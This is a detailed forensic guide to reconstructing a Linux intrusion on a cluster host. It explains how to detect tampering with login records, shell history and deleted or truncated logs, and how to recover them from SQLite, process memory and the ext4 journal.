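Type 8 marks the end of a session. sshd leaves the user name and source blank at logout, so the line has only a process ID, a terminal and a time. No login record (type 7) precedes it, which suggests the session began before the truncation. If svc-train's lastlog record also contains pts/1, the session probably lasted from 02:10 to 02:49, though Linux reuses terminal names.

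If nobody has emptied the file, a logout record without a matching login may mean that a cleaning tool removed records by user name and missed the logout, which doesn't contain one. Log rotation can also separate the two, leaving the login in wtmp.1. A login without a logout usually means that the session is still open or the host crashed.

Some cleaning tools overwrite a record with zeros, which utmpdump prints as type 0 with a date in 1970. Sandfly Security's *Using Linux utmpdump for Forensics and Detecting Log File Tampering* (2019) recommends searching for these lines and using the records before and after them to narrow the time of the missing entry. This works well in btmp on hosts exposed to the internet, where failed logins arrive constantly, but on an isolated cluster the neighbouring records may be days apart.

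Sandfly Security also describes tampering as "100% proof of compromise", which is too strong for zeroed records. A crash can leave zeros at the end of a file that the system was extending. Zeros between two intact logins, with no restart nearby, are much stronger evidence. A 1970 date alone is weaker evidence than zeroed records. Sandfly Security's sample includes a harmless boot record from 1970, probably because the test machine, a Raspberry Pi, had not yet set its clock. inversecos' *Detecting Linux Anti-Forensics Log Tampering* suggests looking for any entry dated 1970, which would also flag this harmless record.

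The file's length should be a multiple of the record size. On x86-64, 310 records take 119,040 bytes, so a file of 119,140 bytes has 100 bytes left over. Someone may have edited the file badly, but a software bug or a write interrupted by a crash or full disk could also be the cause. The Ubuntu bug report *libc6* describes 32-bit programs that misread these records because they expect a 64-bit time, and warns of further trouble if such programs start to write them. The C library cuts off an incomplete record before it adds a new one, so the extra bytes may disappear later.

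Times normally increase from one record to the next. If they don't, someone may have inserted or rearranged records, but a clock correction is more likely. Hosts often write their boot record before synchronising their clocks. Some programs also write a pair of records with the old and new times when they change the clock, and investigators should look for these near the point where the times go backwards.

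inversecos also compares the modification time of wtmp with its last record and expects them always to match. A later mismatch may mean that someone edited the file. Restoring it from a backup or copying it without its original times has the same effect, and small differences can arise if a program notes the time slightly before it writes. The test also has a short useful life, because the next login or logout makes the times match again. On g17, an empty wtmp with a modification time of 02:47 would date the truncation, but a logout at 02:49 would have replaced that time.

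A careful tool can remove whole records and restore the file's modification time, so that the file passes all of these checks. Investigators also need to compare wtmp with lastlog and the login messages in the systemd journal. If lastlog contains a login from yesterday that isn't in wtmp or wtmp.1, someone has probably removed the wtmp record, unless the program that handled the login failed to write one.

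### Why distributions are replacing the old files

On x86-64, the old formats store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds, which overflows on 19 January 2038 if read as a signed number. Kukuk (2023), in *Y2038*, explains why SUSE moved away from utmp and describes other faults in the design. An ordinary user can block updates by locking the files, so a missing record does not necessarily mean that someone with root removed it. Programs also count sessions differently, so a user with five terminal windows may appear once on one desktop and six times on another.

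Since version 2.40, the GNU C library has treated login timestamps as unsigned, which postpones the 2038 problem to 2106, although GNU still expects programs to stop using the old interfaces. In March 2026, a C library developer planned to make the functions behind these files do nothing, possibly from version 2.44, according to a message quoted by Lefevre (2026). *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs* (Coopersmith, 2026), the release announcement forwarded in July, does not list that change. If a later version includes it, some programs will stop adding login records even if nobody has tampered with the system.

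Two replacements, wtmpdb and lastlog2, use SQLite, a database engine that keeps each database in one file. wtmpdb has one row per session, with the user, login time, logout time, terminal, remote host and the service that handled the login. lastlog2 stores each account's latest login under its username instead of its numeric user ID.

By default, lastlog2 lists only accounts that still exist, but its database may also contain entries for deleted accounts, according to *lastlog2(8)*. If an intruder created an account, used it and deleted it, investigators may therefore still find its last login by opening the database directly. The recorded time is easy to change, because lastlog2 has options to clear an account's record or set it to the current time. Importing an old lastlog file also overwrites newer entries, so an outdated login time may have an innocent cause.

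btmp has no equivalent in wide use. Bakshansky (2026), in *Modernizing Linux authentication logs (lastlog, btmp, utmp, wtmp) with SQLite*, proposes moving all four files to SQLite.

### What Debian 13 changed

Debian 13 removed the commands last, lastb and lastlog, and it stopped providing /run/utmp. The commands' replacements are optional, as Debian's *trixie* explains, and their PAM modules need the administrator's approval. A normal Debian 13 host may therefore have no login database, and Debian's *OpenSSH produces error on logout because utmp is no longer used* (2025) includes an example.

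Some old files may remain in use. Debian's *Release notes suggest to delete /var/log/lastlog* (2025) shows sshd logging an error because it can't find lastlog. That error is a trace of a session, and sshd may still be updating the file on servers that have kept it. Debian's *Y2038-safe replacements for utmp/wtmp and lastlog* (2024) notes that tmux, screen and xterm write to the old wtmp through a shared library. A wtmp file that contains only their entries may look selectively cleaned even if nobody has altered it.

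When an administrator installs wtmpdb after an upgrade, the package converts the existing wtmp file into the new format. *wtmpdb in Debian* (Bower, 2025) says that wtmp.1 needs a manual import. A later version of these Debian instructions adds that the package skips the automatic import if the new database already has entries, for instance because someone logged in by SSH before the administrator installed wtmpdb. The new `last` command may then omit months of logins that are still in the old file.

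Investigators should keep the old wtmp file even after a successful import, because it includes process IDs, which wtmpdb does not store, and they can compare it with the new database. busybox and chkrootkit can still read the old file, according to Debian's *trixie* (2024).

Debian changed the rotation rules several times:

| wtmpdb package | Database file | Default rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0.73.0-3, in Debian's development versions | /var/lib/wtmpdb/wtmp.db | Monthly, without deleting old files |
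| 0.73.0-3, the first version in Debian 13 | /var/lib/wtmpdb/wtmp.db | None |
| 0.73.0-3+deb13u1, from Debian 13.2 in November 2025 | /var/log/wtmp.db | Yearly, keeping four old files |

The 13.2 update moves the database to /var/log and leaves a link at the old path. The package's installation script in Debian (2025) does not merge the databases if both locations already contain records, so investigators should check both. From this version on, purging the package deletes the current database and all rotated copies. The package manager's log can show whether an administrator purged it.

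The same update also stopped `last` from reporting an error when it opens an empty database file. It now treats the file as a valid database with no entries, so investigators should check the file's size before concluding that nobody has logged in.

### Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE in late 2026

| Release | Where to look for login history |
|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04 | wtmp, btmp and lastlog |
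| Ubuntu 26.04 | The old files and, if someone installed wtmpdb, /var/log/wtmp.db |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 | wtmp and btmp in the old format |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 | wtmp, btmp and lastlog |
| openSUSE Leap 16, and probably SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16 | wtmpdb; no lastb command |

On newer Ubuntu releases, wtmpdb may miss SSH logins even when it is installed. On Debian, sshd writes to the database directly, and the PAM module skips sshd to avoid duplicates. Rosbrook (2025), in *[ubuntu/questing-proposed] openssh 1:10.0p1-5ubuntu2 (Accepted)*, records that Ubuntu 25.10 builds sshd without wtmpdb support. If the PAM module on such a host also skips sshd, neither one records SSH logins in wtmpdb. Investigators should check the PAM settings for `skip_if=sshd` before treating an absent login as suspicious.

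Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 keeps the old record format but uses an unsigned time field, as Red Hat's *glibc* shows. openSUSE Leap 16 has moved further from the old format, and its `last` command runs wtmpdb. The `lastb` command is missing, and one user in openSUSE's *Leap 16* discussion suggests `lslogins --failed` as a substitute.

### Recovering deleted SQLite rows

A wtmpdb database is an SQLite file and can contain traces of deleted rows. SQLite divides the file into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. When a program deletes a row, SQLite marks the space as free and normally overwrites only its first few bytes. If a whole page becomes unused, SQLite adds it to a list of free pages and may leave its contents in place. The deleted row's user name, times and remote host are often still readable until SQLite reuses the space.

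wtmpdb stores times in microseconds, as journald does, but with the most significant byte first. The byte pattern for finding journal entries from the time of the intrusion therefore works here in reverse order, as 00 06 4c 15.

The row numbers can also reveal a deletion. SQLite gives each new row in this table a number one higher than the current maximum, so if row 501 is missing between 500 and 502, it was probably deleted. But if someone deletes the newest row, the next session gets the same number and no gap remains. Emptying the whole file restarts the numbering at 1. wtmpdb's own rotation command also removes old rows, usually from the beginning of the sequence.

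Deleted rows may not survive in the SQLite database itself. SQLite's secure-delete setting overwrites them with zeros, and Debian and Ubuntu normally build SQLite with it on. The VACUUM command also leaves out unused space when it rebuilds the database.

Even then, an older copy of the row may survive in free disk space. In its default mode, SQLite saves the original version of each page in a temporary `-journal` file before changing the page, so that it can undo an unfinished change. SQLite deletes the file when the change is complete, but the disk blocks that held the file may still contain the row.

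An administrator can switch SQLite to write-ahead logging, which appends new versions of pages to a file ending in `-wal` and copies them into the database later. This file can contain several versions of the same page, including one from before a deletion. SQLite normally deletes the file when the last program closes the database, and sshd and PAM open login databases only briefly, so the file is most likely to survive after a crash or power cut.

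Investigators should copy the database together with any `-journal` or `-wal` file and work on a second copy. Opening the database normally can make SQLite undo an unfinished change or merge the write-ahead log, which would alter the evidence.

### Sessions that leave no login record

sshd writes to wtmp and lastlog only when it gives a session a terminal. A single remote command, a file copy with scp or sftp, or a forwarded port normally has no terminal, so it leaves no record in either file. If someone had copied a checkpoint from g17 with scp, these files would not show it.

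They probably don't show the change to root at 02:12 either, because su and sudo don't normally write to wtmp. wtmpdb can record such changes through its PAM module, and Debian's *utmp in trixie* (2025) includes a sample with a root session opened with su. The commands w and loginctl do not list these sessions.

Shells inside containers are usually missing from all of these databases. `docker exec` and `kubectl exec` start a process through the container runtime, without sshd or a login program, and Slurm can also start a job without a login on the host. Someone could have opened shells in g17's container between 02:14 and 02:41 without adding an entry to wtmp or changing svc-train's record in lastlog.

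## Recovering typed commands from shell history and memory

The shell history files of svc-train and root may still contain the commands typed during the intrusion, including the ones that deleted the logs, because the intruder's clean-up at 02:47 did not include those files. Login records can show that svc-train had a session at 02:10, but not what anyone typed in it.

### When bash writes commands to disk

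When an interactive shell starts, bash loads the account's history file, normally .bash_history, into a list in memory. It adds each command to the list as the user enters it, but updates the file only when the shell exits. The list holds 500 commands by default, according to the GNU Project's *Bash History Facilities*. Ubuntu's start-up files normally raise this to 1,000 and allow 2,000 lines in the file.

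When a session ends, bash usually writes its commands to the history file, creating a new file if someone deleted the old one during the session. If the intruder's session on g17 ended normally at 02:49, two minutes after the clean-up, the clean-up commands should be near the end of root's history file.

The history list contains what the user typed, before bash replaced any variables. A line such as `cp $CKPT /tmp` therefore doesn't show which file the user copied, whereas an audit record of the same command would. Ubuntu's usual settings leave out immediate repetitions and commands that begin with a space. MITRE ATT&CK's *Impair Defenses* describes skipping commands with a leading space as a way to hide them, but notes that some systems do this by default. A command may therefore be missing because the user pasted it with a leading space, without meaning to hide it.

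An account's bash sessions normally share one history file. With the option histappend, which Ubuntu's start-up files turn on, each shell adds its commands to the end of the file. Without it, bash usually appends anyway, and overwrites the file only if the session produced more commands than the history list can hold. Overwriting would erase what other sessions had saved. According to the GNU manual, however, bash overwrites the file whenever histappend is off.

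The order of commands in the file depends on when each shell exited. Suppose an administrator opened a root shell on g17 on Monday and closed it at 08:00 on Tuesday. The administrator's Monday commands would come after the intruder's, even though the administrator typed them first.

Older versions of the bash history file may remain in free disk space. Pomeranz says that bash creates a new file at every exit and recommends comparing recovered versions with the current one. However, when bash only appends commands, it extends the existing file, so old versions are most likely to exist once the file has reached its size limit and bash has started to rewrite it.

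zsh, another common shell, saves nothing on a plain installation until its settings name a history file and a number of commands to keep. It can also write each command immediately, or share commands between open shells, so its file may include a session that later crashed.

### Timestamps in the history file

By default, .bash_history contains no times. If the variable HISTTIMEFORMAT is set, bash writes a line with a # and a Unix timestamp before each command:

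```
#1772504040
docker run -d -v /data/ckpt:/ckpt train:v3
```

Here the user entered the command at 02:14:00 UTC. Plaso, a program that builds timelines, looks for commands stored with a timestamp, so its timelines may leave out commands that have none.

Many history files contain commands both with and without timestamps because someone turned timestamps on later. A support article from CIQ, a Linux company, shows such a file and warns that bash displays wrong dates for the older commands. When bash loads a command without a timestamp, it assigns the current time, as unix-ninja's *Adding timestamps to Bash history* also notes. If bash then rewrites the whole file, it saves those false times. Investigators should therefore read the raw file and be suspicious of long runs of commands with the same time.

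zsh's extended format puts the start time and the duration in seconds before each command, as in `: 1772504040:3;docker ps`. Some settings make zsh write the line before the command has finished, in which case the duration is zero.

When shell history lacks timestamps, investigators can use other traces to date some commands and place the rest between them. If root's history on g17 shows the command that started the container and, later in the same session, the one that removed it, the commands listed between them ran between 02:14 and 02:41.

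### What the state of the file suggests

Intruders often clear shell histories. MITRE ATT&CK lists the groups APT41 and Aquatic Panda among those that have done it on Linux or with bash. But every suspicious state of the file can also have an ordinary cause:

| State of the file | Malicious cause | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Someone deleted it | The account never finished an interactive bash session, or uses another shell |
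| Empty | Someone emptied it | A user cleared it after typing a password by mistake |
| Shortened | Someone removed lines | bash trimmed it to the size limit |
| Linked to /dev/null, which discards all data | Someone wanted to stop bash from saving commands | An administrator wanted to keep passwords off the disk |
| Older than the last login | Someone stopped the shell from saving its history | The shell is still open or crashed, or the login ran only one command |

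MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) recommends the link to /dev/null as a defence, because intruders search histories for passwords. Investigators can compare g17 with other hosts in the cluster. If all of them have the link, it probably came from the standard configuration. A link that exists only on g17 and dates from 02:30 would be much more suspicious.

An empty history file may also result from routine support work. CIQ's article suggests backing up the history and then clearing it to remove the misleading dates.

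Bash itself may have shortened a history file, because it trims the file when a shell starts as well as when it exits. A shell that starts without Ubuntu's usual settings applies bash's default limit of 500 lines, which could remove three quarters of a 2,000-line file. An investigator's own login could cause this, so the history files should be among the first things to copy.

If the bash history file was last modified before the user's last login, the shell may have ended abruptly. Bash doesn't save the session's history when the shell itself is killed, but digi.ninja's *Hiding from Bash history* (2018) reports that it does when the user's SSH program dies.

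### Recovering commands from a running shell

While an intruder's shell is still open, its commands exist only in memory. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a live collection will miss them if it copies only files, and cutting the power will destroy them.

Investigators can search a full memory image for the commands or copy just the shell's heap, the part of memory where a program keeps data it creates while running. `/proc/<pid>/maps` lists the heap's address, and root can normally read the heap through `/proc/<pid>/mem`. A shell's heap is rarely more than a few megabytes, so copying it takes seconds even on a host with 2 TB of memory.

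On a 64-bit host, bash keeps a 24-byte entry for each command, as Ligh (2013), in *MoVP II*, explains:

| Starts at byte | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the command's text |
| 8 | Address of the timestamp's text |
| 16 | Address of optional extra data |

The timestamp has the same form as in the file, a # followed by digits, and bash keeps it in memory even when it writes no times to disk. Commands have no common pattern to search for, so Volatility starts from the timestamps:

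1. It finds every # in the shell's heap.
2. It searches the heap for places that contain the address of one of these characters.
3. It subtracts 8 from each such location to find the start of a possible entry.
4. It reads the command's address from the entry, discards entries that make no sense, and sorts the rest by time.

For example, the text `#1772504040` might be at address 0x55d0c0a41230. If Volatility finds that address stored at 0x55d0c0a3f988, the entry starts at 0x55d0c0a3f980, and its first eight bytes hold the address of the docker command.

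The search may list commands entered within the same second in the wrong order. Volatility 3 (Volatility Foundation, 2019) examines only processes named bash, sh or dash, so it would skip a copy of bash that an intruder had renamed. The older version that Ligh describes had an option to search every process.

The times can also mislead. Commands that the shell loaded from a file without timestamps all have the time at which the shell started. In Pomeranz's example, `df -h` and `reboot` both appear at 21:33:24, 30 seconds before the first command of the new session. The `reboot` came from an earlier session, although its time makes it look as if someone had just tried to restart the machine. The shared time is still useful because it shows when the shell started. For commands typed in the session itself, the time is normally as accurate as the host's clock, but an intruder with root could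 alter it.

A shell's memory also contains its variables, which can include encryption keys, according to CrowdStrike's *Programs Hacking Programs*. The variables may show whether someone changed the history settings during the session.

### What survives after clearing or exit

In bash, clearing the history list in memory and changing the history file are separate operations, as the source code in Debian's *history.def* shows. An intruder who clears only the list leaves commands from earlier sessions in the file, and emptying only the file leaves the list in memory. Settings that stop bash from saving the file also usually leave the list intact, unless someone has set the list's size to zero.

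Clearing the shell's history list frees its memory without wiping it. Block and Dewald (2017), in *Linux memory forensics*, examined how the GNU C Library manages the heap. On a 64-bit system, freeing a piece of memory overwrites its first 8 to 32 bytes, and the rest normally stays until the program reuses the space.

If bash uses this library's heap, as it does on most major distributions, overwriting even the first 8 bytes of each freed block defeats Volatility's usual search. The 11-character timestamp loses its # and most of its digits, and the history entry loses the address of the command. The end of a long command can still survive. If freeing overwrites the first 16 bytes of the docker command above, `/data/ckpt:/ckpt train:v3` remains without its timestamp, and a plain text search can find it. Ligh mentions an option that prints entries bash may have freed, but warns that the output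 can be long.

Block and Dewald found that the password manager KeePassX usually reused the memory of freed passwords within seconds or minutes, though text in larger freed areas might last for hours. Freed commands may last longer in an idle shell, which uses its heap much less than a graphical program does, but Block and Dewald did not test this.

Block and Dewald tested history recovery on a running zsh process with 142 commands. zsh stores timestamps as plain numbers, so searching memory for the # character found nothing. They instead searched for a known command, found the structure that pointed to it, and saw that each structure linked to the ones before and after it. Their software follows these links to list the history. It also recovers each command's start and end times, which could show how long a checkpoint took to copy. They published sample output but no recovery rate, and they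 did not test a cleared history.

Once a shell exits, the kernel frees its memory and Volatility has no process to search. Text from the shell may remain in RAM, where a memory image can capture it, until another program reuses the space, which could happen quickly on a busy training host. Parts of a shell's memory may also be on disk, in swap space or, if the shell crashed, in /var/lib/systemd/coredump, where Nikkel suggests looking for memory dumps.

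Failing to find commands in a memory image is weak evidence that nobody typed any. *A Temporal Study on Memory Forensics Artifacts Extraction*, by Arrus, Sanna and colleagues, reports that in repeated memory captures of test machines, Volatility recovered 65% to 85% of processes on Linux and 80% to 95% on Windows. The study did not test recovery of shell commands, and its only Linux system was a virtual machine with 4 GB of memory. But if Volatility misses a process, it can't search that process's heap for commands. Separate carving tools found data that Volatility had missed, so a text search of the whole image is worth doing.

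### Other programs that remember commands and destinations

Python's interactive mode normally saves its input to .python_history when it exits, without timestamps. IPython, a more capable version that researchers often use, keeps an SQLite database at .ipython/profile_default/history.sqlite. It normally saves input during the session, so a crash loses little. The database doesn't timestamp individual commands, but it records when each session started and usually when it ended. Jupyter notebooks that run Python normally use the same database. If someone opened a checkpoint in a notebook on g17, the code could be in that database even if bash's history is empty.

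Unlike wtmpdb, IPython never reuses a session number, so a gap remains even if someone deletes the newest session.

The editor vim keeps a .viminfo file that lists recently edited files, the last position in each, search terms and editor commands. Newer versions also store timestamps for many of these. The text viewer less keeps a .lesshst file with search terms and any shell commands the user ran from within less, but not the names of the files viewed. Database clients have their own histories, such as .mysql_history and .psql_history. MySQL's client normally leaves out statements that mention passwords.

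Some users install Atuin, which adds an SQLite history to the shell's own. *Linux Shell Forensic* (Mertens, 2026) shows that Atuin records each command's time, directory, duration and exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. When a user deletes a command, Atuin often only marks the row as deleted, so an investigator can still read it. Atuin can also copy history between machines, so investigators should check the hostname in each row, because a command in g17's database may have run on another host.

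Investigators can check .ssh/known_hosts, which stores the public keys of SSH servers, to find out where someone connected from g17. An entry shows that the account contacted a server, but not that it logged in. An scp transfer to a new server can add an entry even if it leaves nothing in the shell history. Entries have no timestamps, though the file's modification time may date the latest change. Many clusters supply a shared list of known servers or turn off host key checking in their scripts, so a missing entry is weak evidence that no connection was made.

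Ubuntu stores the server names in known_hosts as hashes, which nobody can reverse directly. Pomeranz has published a tool that hashes guessed addresses and compares them with the stored hashes. A modern computer can try all 65,536 possible addresses on a cluster network in less than a second, but an unusual server name may be impossible to guess.

### Why a training host may have no shell history

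bash saves history by default only for interactive shells, a condition that an older manual from the GNU Project states directly. When Slurm runs a job script, or a timer starts a backup, bash reads the commands from a file and normally saves none of them. The scheduler may still have a copy of the script.

A remote command such as `ssh g17 'ls /data/ckpt'` also leaves no history on g17, because sshd runs it in a non-interactive shell. But it may be in the shell history of the machine where someone typed it. The 02:10 login came from another cluster host, so investigators should copy the shell histories and known_hosts files from that host too.

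Commands run inside a container rarely reach the host's history. An interactive bash shell in the container saves its history in a home directory inside the container. That directory is normally part of the writable layer, the host directory that holds every file the container created or changed. The container runtime deletes this layer when it deletes the container. Many small images don't include bash, and their basic shell may not save history. On g17, root's history could contain the command that started the container at 02:14 but none of the commands that ran inside it. An audit rule for program starts would have covered both.

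For an automated account like svc-train, finding a history file can be more revealing than finding none. If the account normally runs only scripts, it should have no .bash_history, so a new file from 02:49 would suggest that someone had used the account interactively.

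## Recovering deleted and emptied logs on ext4

The text of g17's deleted and truncated logs may still be in free blocks on its root disk, because ext4 leaves a file's contents in place when it frees the blocks. However, it erases the list of blocks that belonged to the file. Investigators can sometimes find an older copy of that list in the file-system journal, but only if the host has not overwritten it since the clean-up at 02:47.

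### What deletion and truncation change on disk

ext4 frees a deleted log's inode once its link count, the number of names that refer to it, is zero and no program has the file open. Digital Investigator's *Deleted File Recovery in Ext4*, a forensic blog's test from April 2026, compares an inode before and after this step. The size and the number of extents fell to zero. The modification time, the change time and a separate deletion time all showed the moment of deletion, while the creation time stayed the same.

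An ext4 inode has room for four extents. If a file needs more, ext4 stores them in separate blocks that the inode points to, called the extent tree. In Digital Investigator's test, deletion also erased the starting block and length of each extent in the tree block, though some entries still contained the extent's position within the file. If the surviving positions are 0, 2,048 and 4,096, each of the first two extents was probably 2,048 blocks long, but nothing shows where on the disk they were.

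Theodore Ts'o, ext4's longtime maintainer, explained in a 2021 patch discussion that ext4 and its predecessor, ext3, have cleared these lists since 2001. Deleting a large file may take several steps, and ext4 clears the list as it goes. He said the developers could have avoided this for small deletions, but nobody had complained in two decades.

Older kernels often left another trace, the deleted file's name, in the directory and only made programs skip over it. *ext4: wipe ext4_dir_entry2 upon file deletion* (Rumancik, 2021) made the kernel overwrite the name with zeros. The change arrived in Linux 5.13, so it applies to g17, whose Ubuntu release came with Linux 6.8. Digital Investigator's article still describes the older behaviour.

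Truncation clears the same list of blocks but leaves the file in place:

| Item | Deleted file | Truncated file |
|---|---|---|
| Examples on g17 | Text logs, one systemd journal file | wtmp, audit.log |
| Name | Gone from the directory | Unchanged |
| Inode | Free for a new file to use | Still in use |
| Size and extents | Zero | Zero at first, then new values as the log grows |
| Old blocks | Marked free in the block bitmap | Marked free in the block bitmap |
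| Modification and change times | Time of deletion | Time of truncation, until the next write |
| Deletion time | Time of deletion | Not set |
| Creation time | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Old text | Intact until something overwrites or erases it | Intact until something overwrites or erases it |

A log file's creation time helps to distinguish truncation from replacement. If audit.log on g17 was created months ago but its first entry is from after 02:47, someone probably truncated it. If the file was created at 02:48, a program created it after someone deleted or renamed the old one. The command `debugfs -R "stat /var/log/audit/audit.log" /evidence/root.img` prints the file's creation time and other inode timestamps from an image of the root partition.

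New entries in a truncated log may overwrite some of its old text, because ext4 tends to place new data near the file's inode and could reuse the first freed block. This might do little harm to wtmp. A wtmp file with 310 records took up 30 blocks. The first block held only the ten or eleven oldest records, and the 02:10 login would have been near the end.

A deleted auth.log is much easier to recover if rsyslog still had it open when the investigators cut the power, because ext4 had not yet cleared its inode. The debugfs command `orphan_inodes` lists such files in the image, and `dump` copies their contents by inode number. The deletion time of these inodes may look like a date in 1970, because ext4 can use that field to store the number of the next inode in the orphan list.

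### How the file-system journal stores earlier copies

ext4 groups changes into transactions, usually one every five seconds, or sooner if a program asks the kernel to save a file immediately. In the default mode, called data=ordered, the kernel first writes new file contents to their final place on the disk. It then writes the changed metadata to the file-system journal, and later copies that to its final place too. Only in the slower data=journal mode does the text of a log also pass through the file-system journal, so investigators should check which mode the host used.

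Linux kernel documentation's *Journal (jbd2)* defines the parts of a transaction:

| Block | Type number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | 1 | A list of the disk locations to which the following copies belong |
| Copied blocks | None | Complete copies of changed metadata blocks |
| Revocation | 5 | Blocks that crash recovery must not restore from earlier transactions |
| Commit | 2 | A mark that the transaction is complete, with the time |

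Descriptor, revocation and commit blocks begin with the bytes c0 3b 39 98, followed by the block type and the transaction number. The journal stores numbers with the most significant byte first, unlike the rest of ext4. A commit block from 02:47:00 UTC on 3 March 2026 stores that time, in seconds since 1 January 1970, as 69 a6 4b a4 starting at byte 52.

If ext4 reuses a freed metadata block for a file's contents, revocation prevents crash recovery from overwriting those contents with old metadata. It does not erase the file-system journal's copy of that metadata, so investigators can still read it.

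The file-system journal is a hidden, fixed-size file, normally inode 8. Transactions no longer needed for crash recovery stay readable until newer ones overwrite them. The kernel can also zero or discard the journal's blocks on request, for example when an administrator has to guarantee that deleted data is gone.

ext4 always copies whole blocks. A block is normally 4,096 bytes and an inode 256, so one block holds 16 inodes, and a change to any of them copies all 16. If the inode of g17's deleted journal file shares a block with the inode of a busy text log, every update to the text log also saved a copy of the other inode.

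*Journal*, part of the guide to the recovery program ext4magic from around 2010, gives an example. The file /etc/passwd has inode number 565, which is position 564 counting from zero. Each block holds 16 inodes of 256 bytes, and 564 = 35 × 16 + 4, so the inode is the fifth in its block and starts at byte 4 × 256 = 1,024. The file-system journal contains eight copies of that block, with timestamps from 1 May to 23 May 2010. Few of these copies are likely to reflect a change to /etc/passwd itself.

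The copies in a transaction show the metadata after the change. The transaction that deleted g17's journal file therefore contains the cleared inode. To find the file's blocks, investigators need a copy of the inode from an earlier transaction.

### Recovering a file from an earlier copy of its inode

The deleted systemd journal file on g17 covered 01:50 to 02:47, so it was probably the file that journald was writing at the time. In that case journald created it at 01:50 under the name system.journal. The following numbers are invented, but the steps apply to any deleted file on ext4:

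1. **Find the inode number.** The investigators look in the file-system journal for an earlier copy of the directory's block. A copy from 01:50 links the name system.journal to inode 393,261.
2. **Find the block that holds the inode.** The debugfs command `imap <393261>` gives block 1,572,898 and byte 3,072 within it.
3. **List the copies of that block.** `debugfs -R "logdump -O -b 1572898" /evidence/root.img` shows each transaction that contains one. The option `-O` includes old transactions.
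4. **Choose a copy.** The best one is the latest from before 02:47 in which the inode has a size and no deletion time. Suppose it is in block 118,204 of the file-system journal.
5. **Read the extents.** They start at byte 52 of the inode, after a 12-byte header that starts at byte 40 with 0a f3.
6. **Copy those blocks from the disk image.**

In this example, the first extent consists of these 12 bytes:

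| Bytes | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 00 00 00 00 | Position in the file | Block 0 |
| 00 08 | Length | 2,048 blocks |
| 00 00 | Starting block on disk, upper part | 0 |
| 00 08 19 00 | Starting block on disk, lower part | 1,640,448 |

The file occupied 8 MB from block 1,640,448 onwards. This command copies it from the image:

`dd if=/evidence/root.img of=/evidence/recovered.journal bs=4096 skip=1640448 count=2048`

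If the recovered file begins with LPKSHHRH and contains g17's machine ID and sequence numbers between 48,211 and 51,376, it is very likely the missing one. The debugfs command `icheck` shows whether another file now uses any of its blocks. Even if none does, a temporary file may have overwritten some of them after 02:47 and then been deleted, so the investigators should also check the contents, for example with `journalctl --verify`.

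Investigators can skip the first step for wtmp and audit.log because both files still have their names and inodes. The copy's creation time should match the current inode's, since an older copy of the same inode may belong to a different file.

New entries are added to the end of a log, so an older copy of the inode may list only the first part of the file. If the copy of auth.log's inode dates from 01:30, its extents may not include the blocks with the 02:10 login. The recorded size may also be slightly out of date, so the investigators should copy the last block in full instead of stopping at that size.

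journald reserves disk space before it writes to it, which adds a complication. ext4 marks reserved but unwritten extents by adding 32,768 to their length, so a length of 34,304 means 1,536 reserved blocks. These may contain old data from other files. They may also contain journal entries that journald wrote after the kernel saved the copy, so they are worth recovering too.

If the file had more than four extents, the inode copy points to an extent-tree block. That block is probably empty now, but the file-system journal may hold an earlier copy, which investigators can find with the same `logdump` command.

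Without a usable inode copy, an examiner can compare old copies of the block bitmaps, though this is less precise. Each bitmap block has one bit for each of 32,768 disk blocks, and ext4 copies it to the file-system journal when it changes. Blocks marked as used in the last copy before the clean-up and as free in the copy from the clean-up belonged to files that someone deleted or truncated in between. The comparison does not show which file each block came from or how the blocks were ordered, but it can narrow a search of hundreds of gigabytes to a few thousand blocks.

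### What debugfs and ext4magic can and cannot do

debugfs comes with the standard ext4 tools, and its developers still maintain it. It opens a file system read-only by default and does not replay the file-system journal. Its command for listing deleted inodes sounds ideal for this job, but the manual page *debugfs(8)* warns that it is no use for recovering files on ext3 or ext4, because the block lists are gone. `logdump` may also stop early when it reaches a block without the expected signature. The option `-n` makes it continue.

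ext4magic automates the procedure and can restore whole directory trees with their names, owners and times. ext4magic's *Inode* explains that it can use any inode copy that has no deletion time. The program treats copies with the same change time, size and link count as identical, which keeps its lists short.

In a 2026 test, Digital Investigator used ext4magic to recover files deleted within a chosen period. Its article shows the resulting directories but gives no success rate. According to the article, the developers abandoned ext4magic more than a decade ago, and it no longer works reliably with current ext4 file systems. Ubuntu still packages version 0.3.2. A similar program, extundelete, is also unmaintained. If ext4magic finds nothing on g17, the investigators should repeat the search with debugfs before concluding that no copy exists.

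Old programs are likely to have trouble with the format of the descriptor blocks. Newer file systems normally use a format with longer entries, and a program that expects the short ones would assign the copied blocks to the wrong places on disk. Digital Investigator's *Ext4 Forensics* (March 2026) decodes a file-system journal in the newer format by hand and shows which flags in its first block identify the version.

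Fast commits are another feature that old tools cannot parse. When a program calls fsync to save a file immediately, ext4 can write a short description of the change instead of full copies of the metadata blocks. Ubuntu does not normally enable the feature, so an administrator has to. With it on, the file-system journal may contain fewer intermediate copies of an inode, because ext4 writes full copies only at the next ordinary transaction.

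Fast commits can also help investigators. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a record of a deleted name contains the name and the inode numbers of the directory and the file. Other records list the extents that ext4 added to a file. But each full commit makes the earlier fast commits obsolete and frees their space, so these records may last only seconds on a busy host.

### How far back the file-system journal goes

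The time covered by the file-system journal depends on its size and how fast the host fills it. Digital Investigator gives default sizes of 128 MB to 1 GB. Current tools normally choose 1 GB for a file system of 128 GB or more, but the defaults Sandeen discussed in 2008 went no higher than 128 MB for the usual block size. An old installation keeps its original journal size unless an administrator changes it.

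Suppose g17 writes 40 blocks to its file-system journal every five seconds, or eight per second. At that rate, a 128 MB journal (32,768 blocks) fills in 4,096 seconds, and a 1 GB journal (262,144 blocks) fills in 32,768 seconds.

| Size | Time covered | Oldest copy at 09:30 | Highest rate at which copies from 02:47 would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 MB | 68 minutes | 08:22 | About 7 blocks every 5 seconds |
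| 1 GB | 9.1 hours | 00:24 | About 54 blocks every 5 seconds |

The investigators arrive 6 hours and 43 minutes after the deletion, so at this rate only the larger file-system journal would still contain the inode copy they need. It would also contain the directory copy from 01:50.

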